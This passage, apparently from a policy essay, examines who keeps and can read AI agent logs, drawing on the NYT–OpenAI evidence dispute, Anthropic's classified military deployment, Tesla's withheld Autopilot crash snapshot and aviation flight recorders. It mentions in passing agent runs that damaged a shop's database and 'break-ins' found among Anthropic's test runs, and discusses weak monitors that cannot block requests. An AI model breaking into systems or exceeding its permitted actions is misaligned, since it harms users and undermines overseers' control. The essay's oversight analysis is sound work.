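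In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### The claim that OpenAI destroyed evidence

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for destroying some evidence and hiding its ability to search the rest. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations in its defence. They also want the court to find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have shown, systematic reproduction of their work, and to tell the jury so.

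They allege that OpenAI has deleted billions of consumer chats and almost all its API logs since the Times sued. They say it also compressed tens of billions of other chats on at least 24 occasions, making them impossible to search. They accuse it of continuing to delete chats after Wang's order and say it therefore had to replace more than a million conversations, about 5% of the sample. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.

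OpenAI denies the allegations, which a spokesperson called "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In an August 14 filing, the company argued that it had neither violated the order nor misled the court about its ability to search for copyrighted material (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). No ruling on the motion had surfaced by early November, when the publishers were still waiting for the court to decide whether it could resolve the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

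The complaint about compression seems weak under Rule 37(e) because compressed records still exist. OpenAI planned to retrieve and decompress the 20 million conversations from this kind of storage, and doing so was slow and expensive but possible.

The deletions before May 2025 are harder to judge. OpenAI clearly had some duty to preserve evidence once the Times sued it. But it had told the publishers that it was deleting chats, and Wang refused in January 2025 to make it keep everything. Both facts make it harder to prove that OpenAI was deleting chats to hide them.

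The alleged deletions after May 13 are the most serious, because Wang's order was explicit. If OpenAI disobeyed it, another part of Rule 37 lets the court impose penalties without proof that the company meant to hide anything. Wang said at a hearing in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied. The publishers claim that OpenAI took no steps to comply, but that is hard to reconcile with the agreement they signed in October 2025, which refers to separate data tables that OpenAI created in response to the order. OpenAI handed over the sample more than two months after its duty to save newly deleted chats had ended, so the court will need to know when the missing conversations disappeared.

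OpenAI and the publishers disagree about whether the company could already search its chat logs, which affects how much reviewing them would cost. In May 2025, a witness for OpenAI told the court that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of chat logs for specific content, and that building one would be very expensive. The publishers say that OpenAI had already searched such logs, and that it had a ready set of 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI says those were copies from the same pool as the sample. Much of the testimony that the publishers quote is blacked out, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The publishers needed about two years and a second, court-ordered interview of the same witness to get the evidence they now rely on. An accident victim without a newspaper's legal budget would probably have had to accept the company's first estimate.

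### The case for deleting logs

A log can harm people who never used the agent. The shop's transcript might contain thousands of customers' addresses, and those customers may not know that the agent exists. They can't ask the developer to delete a record they have never heard of, and if somebody steals it, the customers may suffer more than the shop does.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs the data for a specific purpose. The possibility that a log might be useful one day is not a specific purpose. People can also demand that a company erase their data, unless an exception applies, such as when the company needs the data for a legal claim. A US court order does not automatically justify keeping the data, because the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as grounds for processing only if it comes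 from EU law or the law of a member state. For several months in 2025, OpenAI may therefore have been under a US order to keep records that European law required it to delete. The later agreement ended the requirement to keep the European data, but it does not give a reason.

Businesses that use OpenAI's models for work such as legal research and healthcare have their own confidentiality duties, and they rely on OpenAI's deletion promises when they make promises to their clients. The day after Wang's order, OpenAI (2025) complained in a letter to her that it had to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organizations. If customers can't trust such commitments, some will stop using AI for sensitive work, and others may use it through less careful companies.

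A large store of logs attracts police and litigants as well as thieves. OpenAI says it can use the preserved chats only to meet legal obligations, but a search warrant or an order in an unrelated case would also create a legal obligation. A company can be sure of protecting a record from every future demand only by not having it. The users whose chats OpenAI had to keep had no part in the copyright dispute, and most had no reason to expect it to affect them.

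The records that investigators need are also very rare. OpenAI said that fewer than 6 in 100,000 of the conversations it had to preserve could be relevant to the publishers' claims. Break-ins were about as rare among the test runs in Anthropic's first search. Storing everyone's records to catch so few cases intrudes on many people's privacy for little benefit.

These arguments are strong against keeping everything forever, but less convincing against keeping agent logs for a fixed period and letting only a few people read them, because finding out what an agent did is a specific purpose. EU law itself requires companies to keep logs of some AI systems. Knowing that relevant records are rare doesn't help a custodian decide which ones to delete, since the run that damaged the shop's database looks like any other until somebody notices the missing addresses.

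### Zero data retention and its exceptions

OpenAI told business customers with zero data retention contracts that Wang's order did not affect them, because the company stored none of their prompts or answers. A court can punish a company for destroying evidence, but under this kind of contract the developer never stores the evidence. The customer can still keep its own logs.

This means the developer can't search old runs, the way Anthropic searched runs from its tests. If the customer's software doesn't save transcripts, a complete record may not exist. The reasoning trace is especially likely to be lost, because the developer doesn't store it and the customer may never see it in readable form.

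According to OpenAI's guide to its Responses API, OpenAI encrypts the model's reasoning for these customers and sends it to their software, which returns it with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped. If the shop saved the encrypted reasoning, it would have the best available evidence of why its agent deleted the column, but only OpenAI could decrypt it.

Even under "zero" retention contracts, the companies could keep some data. OpenAI's API documentation in 2025 listed features that the contracts could not cover because they work by storing data, such as uploaded files and saved conversation threads. OpenAI could also keep an image for human review if an automated scan suggested that it showed child sexual abuse. Anthropic's contracts at that time let it keep the results of its safety classifiers. An agent that works for days often relies on stored files and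 saved state, so it is more likely than a simple chatbot to use features outside the contract.

Anthropic now makes a much larger exception, because it also keeps these customers' data for at least 30 days when they use the models it considers most dangerous if misused. A customer that insists on zero data retention can't use these models unless it has a temporary exemption. The rule makes sense for safety, because a request to find a flaw in a program can be innocent, and a developer may recognize an attack only after comparing many requests from the same customer over several days.

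The exception would also preserve evidence of accidents, but perhaps only of those that somebody notices within about a month.

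## Military and classified use that the developer cannot review

Anthropic receives no prompts or outputs from the US military's classified networks, regardless of the retention period it sets. Claude runs there on machines that Anthropic's staff cannot access, so the company depends on the government or a contractor to report how the model behaved. This arrangement became public in 2026 through a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

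### What the military reportedly used Claude for

In late 2024, Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and the police. According to Scientific American, the platform's cloud is cleared for information up to the "secret" level. In March 2025, the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation as examples of its uses.

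Two people with knowledge of the matter said that the US military used Claude during the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had access through Palantir, but the newspaper could not establish exactly what Claude did, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. In March, the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

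None of these reports makes clear whether Claude acted as an agent, running searches and commands by itself, or only answered analysts' questions. An action log would show which it did.

### The question to Palantir

After the raid, someone at Anthropic asked someone at Palantir about it, but accounts of the question differ. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to know whether the military had used Claude, which would mean that the company did not know if its model had been involved. The Journal's sources said that an employee asked how the military had used Claude. The Palantir executive took the question as disapproval, according to a report in The Hill that Fortune (2026) cites. Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised any concerns, or had discussed the raid with Palantir beyond standard operating conversations, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to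 back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic had refused to drop its usage policy's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of contracts for national security systems. One of the reasons Under Secretary Emil Michael cited was that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about a military operation.

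Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California examined this claim in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She did not name the operation or the vendor, though the details she gave fit the reports about Maduro and Palantir. She found that the official record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

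At a hearing in July, Lin asked the government's lawyer what the executive had asked. The lawyer replied that this was not suitable for the public record, according to Parloff (2026) in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. He also argued that no company executive should be questioning how and why the military uses the company's technology. But a developer with no access to the logs has few ways to learn this other than asking. If a question to the integrator (the contractor that builds the model into a working system) counts as a sign of disloyalty, the next developer will probably not ask.

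### What Anthropic can see

Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts or directly see how the department uses the model. She does not mention outputs separately, but Anthropic presumably cannot see those either. Claude Gov includes a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and Lin does not say who can. The monitor cannot block anything.

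After Anthropic delivers a model to the department or a main contractor, it cannot change the model or shut it down. The department and the cloud companies test each new model before use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback, so it learns about the failures that the department notices and decides to report.

These findings rest on evidence from Anthropic, which had an interest in them because the department had justified the designation largely by claiming that Anthropic had hidden access to its deployed models, and Anthropic needed to disprove that. But the government runs the networks and had a strong reason to contradict the evidence if it could, and it withdrew the claim instead.

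### What OpenAI says about its own deployment

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War on February 27, 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) claims stronger guarantees than Anthropic had. The department may use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI runs the safety software around the models and can update its classifiers, the programs that label text as acceptable or not. Some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearances and stay "in the loop". OpenAI says these measures will let it "independently verify" that the department respects its bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

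If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, the company can detect some misuse that Anthropic could not. But OpenAI does not say who stores the prompts and outputs, or for how long. It also does not say whether its cleared staff may read them, search old transcripts, or report a violation to anyone outside the classified system.

Storing requests matters because a classifier that checks them one at a time can miss mass surveillance. A request to match a list of phone numbers against a list of addresses looks the same whether the people on the lists are foreign soldiers or American protesters. A reviewer might have to compare thousands of requests over several weeks to see the difference.

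OpenAI's published contract terms would also be hard to check from a log alone. They forbid using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires ...". A reviewer would need to know which policy covered the operation and whether an officer approved the strike, and the transcript may not show either. Under another term, the department will not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance. A prompt can be good evidence of what an analyst asked for but is weaker evidence of intent.

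### Who holds the log on a classified network

At least four organizations can be involved. Neither Lin's account of the undisputed facts nor OpenAI's announcement shows which of them keeps a complete transcript, so part of the table is inferred from how such systems usually work.

| Organization | What it holds | Who may read it | Who may delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency using the model | Probably prompts, outputs and network logs | Cleared staff who need them for their work, and official reviewers | The agency, under federal records rules |
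| Integrator, such as Palantir | Probably requests, tool calls and results that pass through its platform | Cleared staff, within limits set by contract; the terms are not public | Not public |
| Cloud host | Probably machine and access logs, and stored data that may be encrypted | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic | No prompts and no risk scores | Nobody at the company | Nobody at the company |
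| OpenAI | Its classifiers process the text; whether it stores any is not public | Cleared staff may see some of it; the extent is not public | Not public |

The integrator may well have the most useful records. Its software decides which documents the model receives and carries out the model's tool calls, so its logs could show whether a bad document caused a wrong answer from Claude. The cloud host may have fewer records than expected. Bedrock, Amazon's commercial service for running models, does not log prompts and responses until the customer turns logging on. If a classified service works the same way, a full transcript exists only because somebody at the agency or the integrator decided to keep one.

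An agency can also stop using a model before anyone has reviewed its work. In March, the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, and its lawyer told Lin in July that the removal would finish by September 30. The department can remove a model without deleting its logs, and it has a duty to preserve any that are relevant to Anthropic's lawsuits. The public does not know whether it copied the logs before closing the accounts.

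### The rules on deleting federal records

The Federal Records Act defines a federal record as recorded information, in any format and classified or not, that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and that is worth preserving, for example as evidence of the agency's decisions or operations. An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule approved by the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives. This is stricter than the rules for most private companies.

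How long an agency keeps an agent's transcript depends on what kind of record it considers the transcript to be. The National Archives lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records, the working material for a later record, once they have finished the later record and no longer need the material. An analyst who asks Claude to summarize 200 intercepted messages might file the finished report and treat the prompts and drafts as working material. If the report named the wrong man, an investigator would need those drafts to find out why.

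The exception does not cover records needed as evidence of decision-making, so on a fair reading an agency should keep the transcript of an AI agent that recommended a target. But the agency is the first to decide whether the exception applies, usually before anyone outside knows the transcript exists. Which schedule the department applies to Claude's logs is not public.

A contractor's copy of the logs may not be a federal record. Data that a contractor creates for the government's use becomes a federal record if the contractor delivers it or the government has legal control of it. Palantir's logs would qualify if its contract gives the department legal control of them, but a log that Palantir keeps only to maintain its own software might not.

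A wartime exception also allows the head of an agency to have records at military sites outside the continental United States destroyed if keeping them would harm the country's interests. It applies during a war or when a foreign attack appears imminent, and the official who orders the destruction has six months to report it to the Archivist. The rule is sensible for a base that an enemy is about to capture, because officials there should not have to wait for permission.

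Wilfully destroying federal records is a crime. An agency that learns of unlawful destruction must tell the Archivist, who can ask the Attorney General to recover the records. Private citizens generally cannot sue to stop a particular deletion, so enforcement relies mainly on the government reporting itself.

### Who can still review a classified log

The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can demand records from its offices and subpoena them from contractors. These powers could cover the copies held by the agency, the integrator and the cloud host, so the inspector general is the reviewer best placed to assemble a complete log. But the Secretary of Defense may block an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he considers this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary has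 another 30 days to give Congress his reasons. The office is also less secure than its legal powers suggest, since Trump dismissed its head in January 2025 along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

An inspector general also needs the records to have been kept. In December 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general reported on Hegseth's use of Signal to discuss strikes in Yemen. The app had automatically deleted some of the messages, so investigators relied on the text published by a magazine whose editor had been added to the chat by mistake. If an agent's transcript is deleted, investigators are unlikely to find an outside copy.

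Congress can review classified logs through its armed services and intelligence committees, whose members and cleared staff may read secret material. The Defense Department must notify the defense committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, such as a raid to capture someone outside a declared war zone. The notice does not automatically include the software's records, so to get them the committees have to know that an AI system was involved and request them. If the department refuses, they can issue a subpoena, but enforcing one against the executive branch is slow and often fails.

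Company staff with security clearances would probably understand a transcript best, because they know how the model tends to fail. But they can read a particular file only if the agency also agrees that they need it for their work. Anthropic has held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and still could not see any prompts. OpenAI's staff may have better access, but what they learn stays classified, so they could not describe a serious failure to uncleared colleagues without the government's permission.

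### How the state secrets privilege works

If a dispute over an agent's actions reaches court, the government can use the state secrets privilege to withhold the log. Only the government can claim or waive the privilege, whereas a company can choose to reveal its own trade secrets. The Supreme Court set out the main rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A military plane had crashed while testing secret electronics, and the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

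The Court let the Air Force withhold the document. To withhold evidence on this ground, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and then make a formal claim. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, and may do so without reading the document. The more a party needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but even the greatest need does not override a valid claim.

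The government declassified the report decades later. It described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. In 2005, a federal appeals court still refused to reopen the case, because even ordinary details about the plane might have seemed sensitive at the time. The case shows why it is risky for a court to rule on a secrecy claim without reading the document, since the report that the government called secret was also the best evidence of its negligence.

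If an agent picked out the wrong house for a strike and the victims' family sued the developer, the government could intervene and claim the state secrets privilege over the transcript. The family would have to continue without it, and the court would dismiss the case if it could not try it fairly without revealing secrets. Without the transcript, the developer might be unable to show that an analyst had ignored the agent's warning.

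The privilege could also make a contract harder to enforce. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the contractors could not present their defence without revealing secrets, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit. OpenAI says it could end its agreement if the department broke the terms, but if the only proof of a breach were a classified log, a court might likewise decline to decide who was right.

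According to Parloff, the government did not invoke the privilege at the July hearing. When Lin asked whether any agencies had expanded their use of Claude, the government's lawyer objected that the question called for confidential national security information and said he was not authorized to answer. Anthropic's lawyer suggested that the judge could discuss the matter in private.

### Secrecy against the developer's need to know

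The case for restricting these logs is strong. The transcript of a raid might include a target's location, an informant's name and a list of what the analysts did not know. An enemy could use much of this long after the operation. Every extra copy gives foreign spies another chance to steal the logs, and an AI developer is already an attractive target. In its first court filing, the government argued that giving Anthropic access to its warfighting infrastructure would create an "unacceptable risk", according to TribLive.

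The department also objects to a company having influence over military decisions. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Officers in the middle of an operation can't reasonably wait for a supplier's approval. That is an argument against giving the developer a veto, but it has much less force against letting a few cleared employees read a transcript on a government site months later.

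Without such access, the developer cannot check whether its usage policy is followed. Lin calls Anthropic's policy for the department "purely contractual". Anthropic could learn of a violation from a whistleblower, a journalist or the department itself, but not from its own records. Its search of old transcripts covered only its own tests and training, so it could not have found a failure on a military network.

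The restriction also makes the underlying disagreement hard to settle. Anthropic says that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Logs of Claude's military work would be some of the best evidence for or against that view, but Anthropic can't read them. Feedback can help the company correct problems. In 2025, for example, Anthropic learned that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's commercial version of Claude was refusing some legitimate prompts, and it worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. But while users notice a refusal immediately, they may never notice, and so never report, a wrong name in a plausible summary.

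A developer that cannot monitor use can still train the model, before delivery, to refuse certain tasks. That ability worried the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld a parallel designation under a different law on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin had ruled against the first designation in August, and the government's appeal in that case was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Under the Washington ruling, if a developer builds stricter refusals into the model because it lacks logs, it gives the department a reason to exclude it.

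## Tesla's crash data and the flight recorder

An AI developer may have no log to read when its system runs on a classified network, but Tesla had a detailed record of a fatal 2019 car crash in Florida. It received the record within moments of the crash and later told the victims' lawyers that it did not have one. Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, not a language-model agent, but it steers and controls speed by itself, records what it detects and plans, and sends that record to Tesla. Tesla was also the defendant in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the lawsuit over the crash.

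### What the car recorded

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road in Key Largo. Autopilot would have held the car to 45 miles per hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

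The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out mostly undisputed facts. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or brake. Autopilot aborted about 1.65 seconds before the impact. It showed a visual alert but gave no reason. McGee was looking at the floor, so he could not have reported most of these facts.

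Tesla also had records of how McGee drove before that day. In three months of ownership, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shuts off Autopilot because the driver is not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

The most important record was a file that Tesla calls a snapshot, which is the closest thing in a car to an agent's transcript. After a collision, the car's Autopilot computer packs its data into this file and sends it to Tesla, which can use it to make an "augmented video" of what the system detected and planned.

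According to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receiving the snapshot, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard in Teslas. Marking a file this way usually leaves its contents on the chip until the computer needs the space. The police kept the computer for most of the next five years, which probably saved the data.

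### How the plaintiffs recovered it

About two months after the crash, the police investigator, David Riso, took the Autopilot computer and the car's central screen unit to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day. Switching on the computer could start automatic updates that overwrite old files.

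Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and the plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. Its system normally lists each snapshot under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla says it found neither, so it concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In May 2024, it told the court that it had nothing more to produce.

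In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching it on to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence, and the two sides agreed that he could work on the data himself. That October he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents. Within minutes he found the snapshot data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

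The confirmation mattered as much as the data because, without it, Tesla could have continued to believe, or at least say, that the upload had failed. The plaintiffs could disprove this only because the police had kept a machine that Tesla did not control. Greentheonly told the Post that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today because Tesla has tightened access.

### What the court found and what the plaintiffs alleged

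Tesla admits that it had the snapshot all along and failed to hand it over. The plaintiffs also alleged that somebody at Tesla had tried to delete the file from its servers, that Tesla had persuaded the police investigator not to ask for it, and that Tesla had tried to overwrite the copy on the computer once the plaintiffs had access to it. They asked the court to decide the case against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as proven defective.

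Judge Beth Bloom refused in April 2025. She wrote in her sanctions order that Tesla could have searched more carefully, but she was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data or deliberately tried to destroy it. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the snapshot.

According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a software engineer and manager on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. But Bloom found that the snapshot had been on Tesla's servers throughout. Both could be true if somebody removed the database entry but left the files in storage, which would also explain why searches by identifier failed. This is a guess, and even if it is right, it would not show whether the person meant to hide anything.

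Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" and blamed a "ridiculous perfect storm". He told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding the data, because it showed that McGee had time to react. This is a reasonable point about motive, but if Tesla had expected the data to help its defense, it would also have had a strong reason to keep looking for it. Tesla did not know exactly what the file contained until the plaintiffs recovered it.

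Bloom's ruling doesn't prove that Tesla acted innocently either. The plaintiffs had to prove bad faith, a standard she described as exceptionally high. They also had to show that the delay had damaged their case, which was difficult because they had the data three months before the trial. Plaintiffs in this position face a problem either way, because if they recover the missing record, they have lost little besides time and money, and if they don't, they may be unable to prove that the company ever had it.

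Six months later, another Florida judge was harsher, finding that Tesla had shown "deliberate disregard" for two court orders to hand over documents (CleanTechnica, 2025). Those were test documents in a separate case, so the ruling is not evidence of what happened to the snapshot, but it is a good reason not to assume that Tesla's late disclosures are always accidents.

### The verdict and the appeal

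In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette Law School (2025).

Both sides had relied on the recovered snapshot. In the augmented video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At about 91 feet a second, the car was roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds from reaching them. The plaintiffs stressed that the system had detected the danger and given no warning. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have seen it much earlier. The plaintiffs also said that other log data, which Tesla had handed over late, would show the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds, away. A driver might be able to act on a four-second warning, but could do very little with less than two seconds.

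Tesla (2025) complained in a motion for a new trial that three witnesses had testified only about the missing snapshot. Bloom had decided that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. Tesla said this had turned the jury against the company, and quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

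Nobody can tell from the verdict how much of the $200 million reflects Autopilot's design and how much reflects the jury's anger about the data. This makes no practical difference to the plaintiffs, but it means an engineer can't learn much from the verdict about what was wrong with the car.

In February 2026, Bloom upheld the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed. The plaintiffs argue that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On November 9, Tesla was still urging the appeals court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

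### Why the custodian's interest matters even without bad faith

If Tesla's account is entirely true, its employees searched two indexes, found nothing and stopped. They had an explanation that fitted what they saw and also suited the company. The plaintiffs had the same explanation but strong reason to doubt it, so they kept looking until they had examined the computer's contents in detail.

A custodian with something to lose can therefore do a lot of damage just by accepting a convenient answer too early. OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack failed in a similar way, and in both cases outsiders needed a second record to discover the failure.

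Having to pay the other side's costs gives a company little incentive to search harder. It pays only if somebody catches the mistake, and the sum is small next to a verdict of $243 million. If Tesla's complaint about the trial is right, the jury may have imposed the larger penalty, but no company can predict that.

### Who takes the recorder after a plane crash

Aviation deals with this problem by taking control of the evidence away from the companies. The basic rules are in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a treaty signed in Chicago in 1944. The country where an accident happens must open an investigation, and the investigator in charge has unrestricted control over the wreckage and the flight recorders. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the manufacturer.

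In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents. Federal rules require the airline to preserve the wreckage and all recordings until the NTSB takes custody, and the board reads the recorders in its own laboratory. It relies on the manufacturer's engineers to understand the aircraft, but it does not let companies send lawyers or insurers to take part.

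The NTSB also controls what these participants may publish. In 2018, it removed Tesla from the investigation of another fatal Autopilot crash, in Mountain View, California, because the company had released information about it without approval. Under METR's terms at OpenAI, by contrast, the company could redact the investigators' report. The NTSB chooses to investigate only a few road crashes, and in Key Largo the Florida Highway Patrol worked without that kind of expertise.

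Annex 13 states that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. US law supports this by barring the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue and use the factual findings of the board's investigators, but they have to prove fault separately.

This arrangement gives companies and crews less reason to hide their mistakes. It also lets investigators recommend a change without having to prove that anyone was negligent. The drawback is that an inquiry can explain a death in detail and still leave the family to sue for compensation. *Benavides* involved a lawsuit but no such inquiry. The lawsuit did uncover the snapshot, which the police investigation had failed to do, so litigation can help as well as hinder efforts to find out what happened.

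Cockpit voice recordings have special protection because pilots would resist constant recording more if their last words could end up on television. Annex 13 requires governments to keep the audio from the public. In the United States, the NTSB cannot release the audio but publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. If the transcript is not enough for a fair trial, a judge can let the parties to a lawsuit hear the recording under a confidentiality order.

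State custody of crash data does not guarantee openness. In 2022, a China Eastern airliner crashed, killing all 132 people on board. Three years later, China's aviation regulator, which led the investigation, had not published a final report. The state owns the airline, so the regulator may also have had a conflict of interest.

### Why voice recordings became longer

An airliner normally carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions, and keeps at least the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder stores speech and other sounds. For decades it kept only the last 30 minutes, until regulators raised this to two hours. Both record in a loop, so new data replaces the oldest.

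Two hours of audio is enough for many crashes because the impact cuts the power and stops the recorder. It is too little when the aircraft flies on for hours after the trouble starts. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, is thought to have flown for about seven hours. Even if searchers had found its voice recorder, the device would probably have recorded over the audio from when the plane left its course.

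Less serious incidents raise the same problem. In 2017, an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four other aircraft were waiting. The airline flew the plane again the next morning, before its senior managers knew how serious the incident was, and the recorder erased the cockpit conversation. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after take-off. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time to save the recording.

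The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, now calls for large airliners built from 2022 to carry voice recorders that hold 25 hours of audio. In 2024, the US Congress gave airlines six years to fit such recorders to planes already in service. The US regulator had at first proposed requiring them only on new aircraft, partly because refitting old ones is expensive.

A longer recording would not have helped investigators trace the factory error behind the Alaska Airlines accident. The panel came off because workers at Boeing's factory had removed it and put it back without four bolts. Boeing told the NTSB it could find no record of the work, and security video that might have shown who did it had already been overwritten. The investigators depended on the manufacturer's records for that part of the inquiry, much as the plaintiffs in *Benavides* depended on Tesla's.

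### Where the comparison with agents fails

A flight data recorder has a fixed format. For newer airliners, US rules list 88 kinds of measurement and how often the device must take each one. By contrast, an agent may use a new tool every day, and much of its log is free text. A regulator could require a time, a session identifier, and the input and output of every tool call, but it could not list in advance everything that might matter in a web page or a reasoning trace.

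One aviation rule would transfer easily to AI agents. Airlines must keep the documents needed to convert raw recorder data into readable values. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had the data on a chip but needed a hacker to decode it. An online shop that had saved its agent's encrypted reasoning would be worse off, because only the developer could decrypt it.

An agent's log is harder to secure than a flight recorder. An investigator can take a recorder to a laboratory, but four or five organizations may each hold part of an agent's log, possibly in as many countries. Annex 13 puts the country where the accident happened in charge of the investigation, and it is not obvious which country that is if a laptop in Spain runs a model in Virginia that damages a database in Ireland. An investigator would have to reach every organization before it routinely deletes its records. No public body has this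 role for AI agents, although researchers have proposed one.

Unlike a physical flight recorder, a digital log can be copied, so its custodian can hand over a copy and keep working with the original. A second copy held by someone else also makes the log much harder to lose or deny. Tesla's snapshot existed in two places, which settled the dispute over whether it existed. In an agent's log, the reasoning trace most needs an outside copy because often only the developer has it.

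The privacy problem is also larger. A voice recorder captures a few professionals who know it is running, whereas the shop's transcript may include thousands of customers who don't know the agent exists. Investigators could still follow the aviation model of examining everything and publishing only the relevant parts, but many more people would have to trust them, and someone would have to check far more material before publication.

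An agent's failure is also often more like the Air Canada incident than like a crash, because the recorder keeps running and the people in charge may not know that anything has happened. Twenty-five hours of recording is enough in aviation because somebody usually reports a dangerous flight within a day. The shop took weeks to notice its loss, and Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August, so a recorder that kept only the last 25 hours would have erased both records before anyone looked for them.

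## What EU and US law requires developers and deployers to keep

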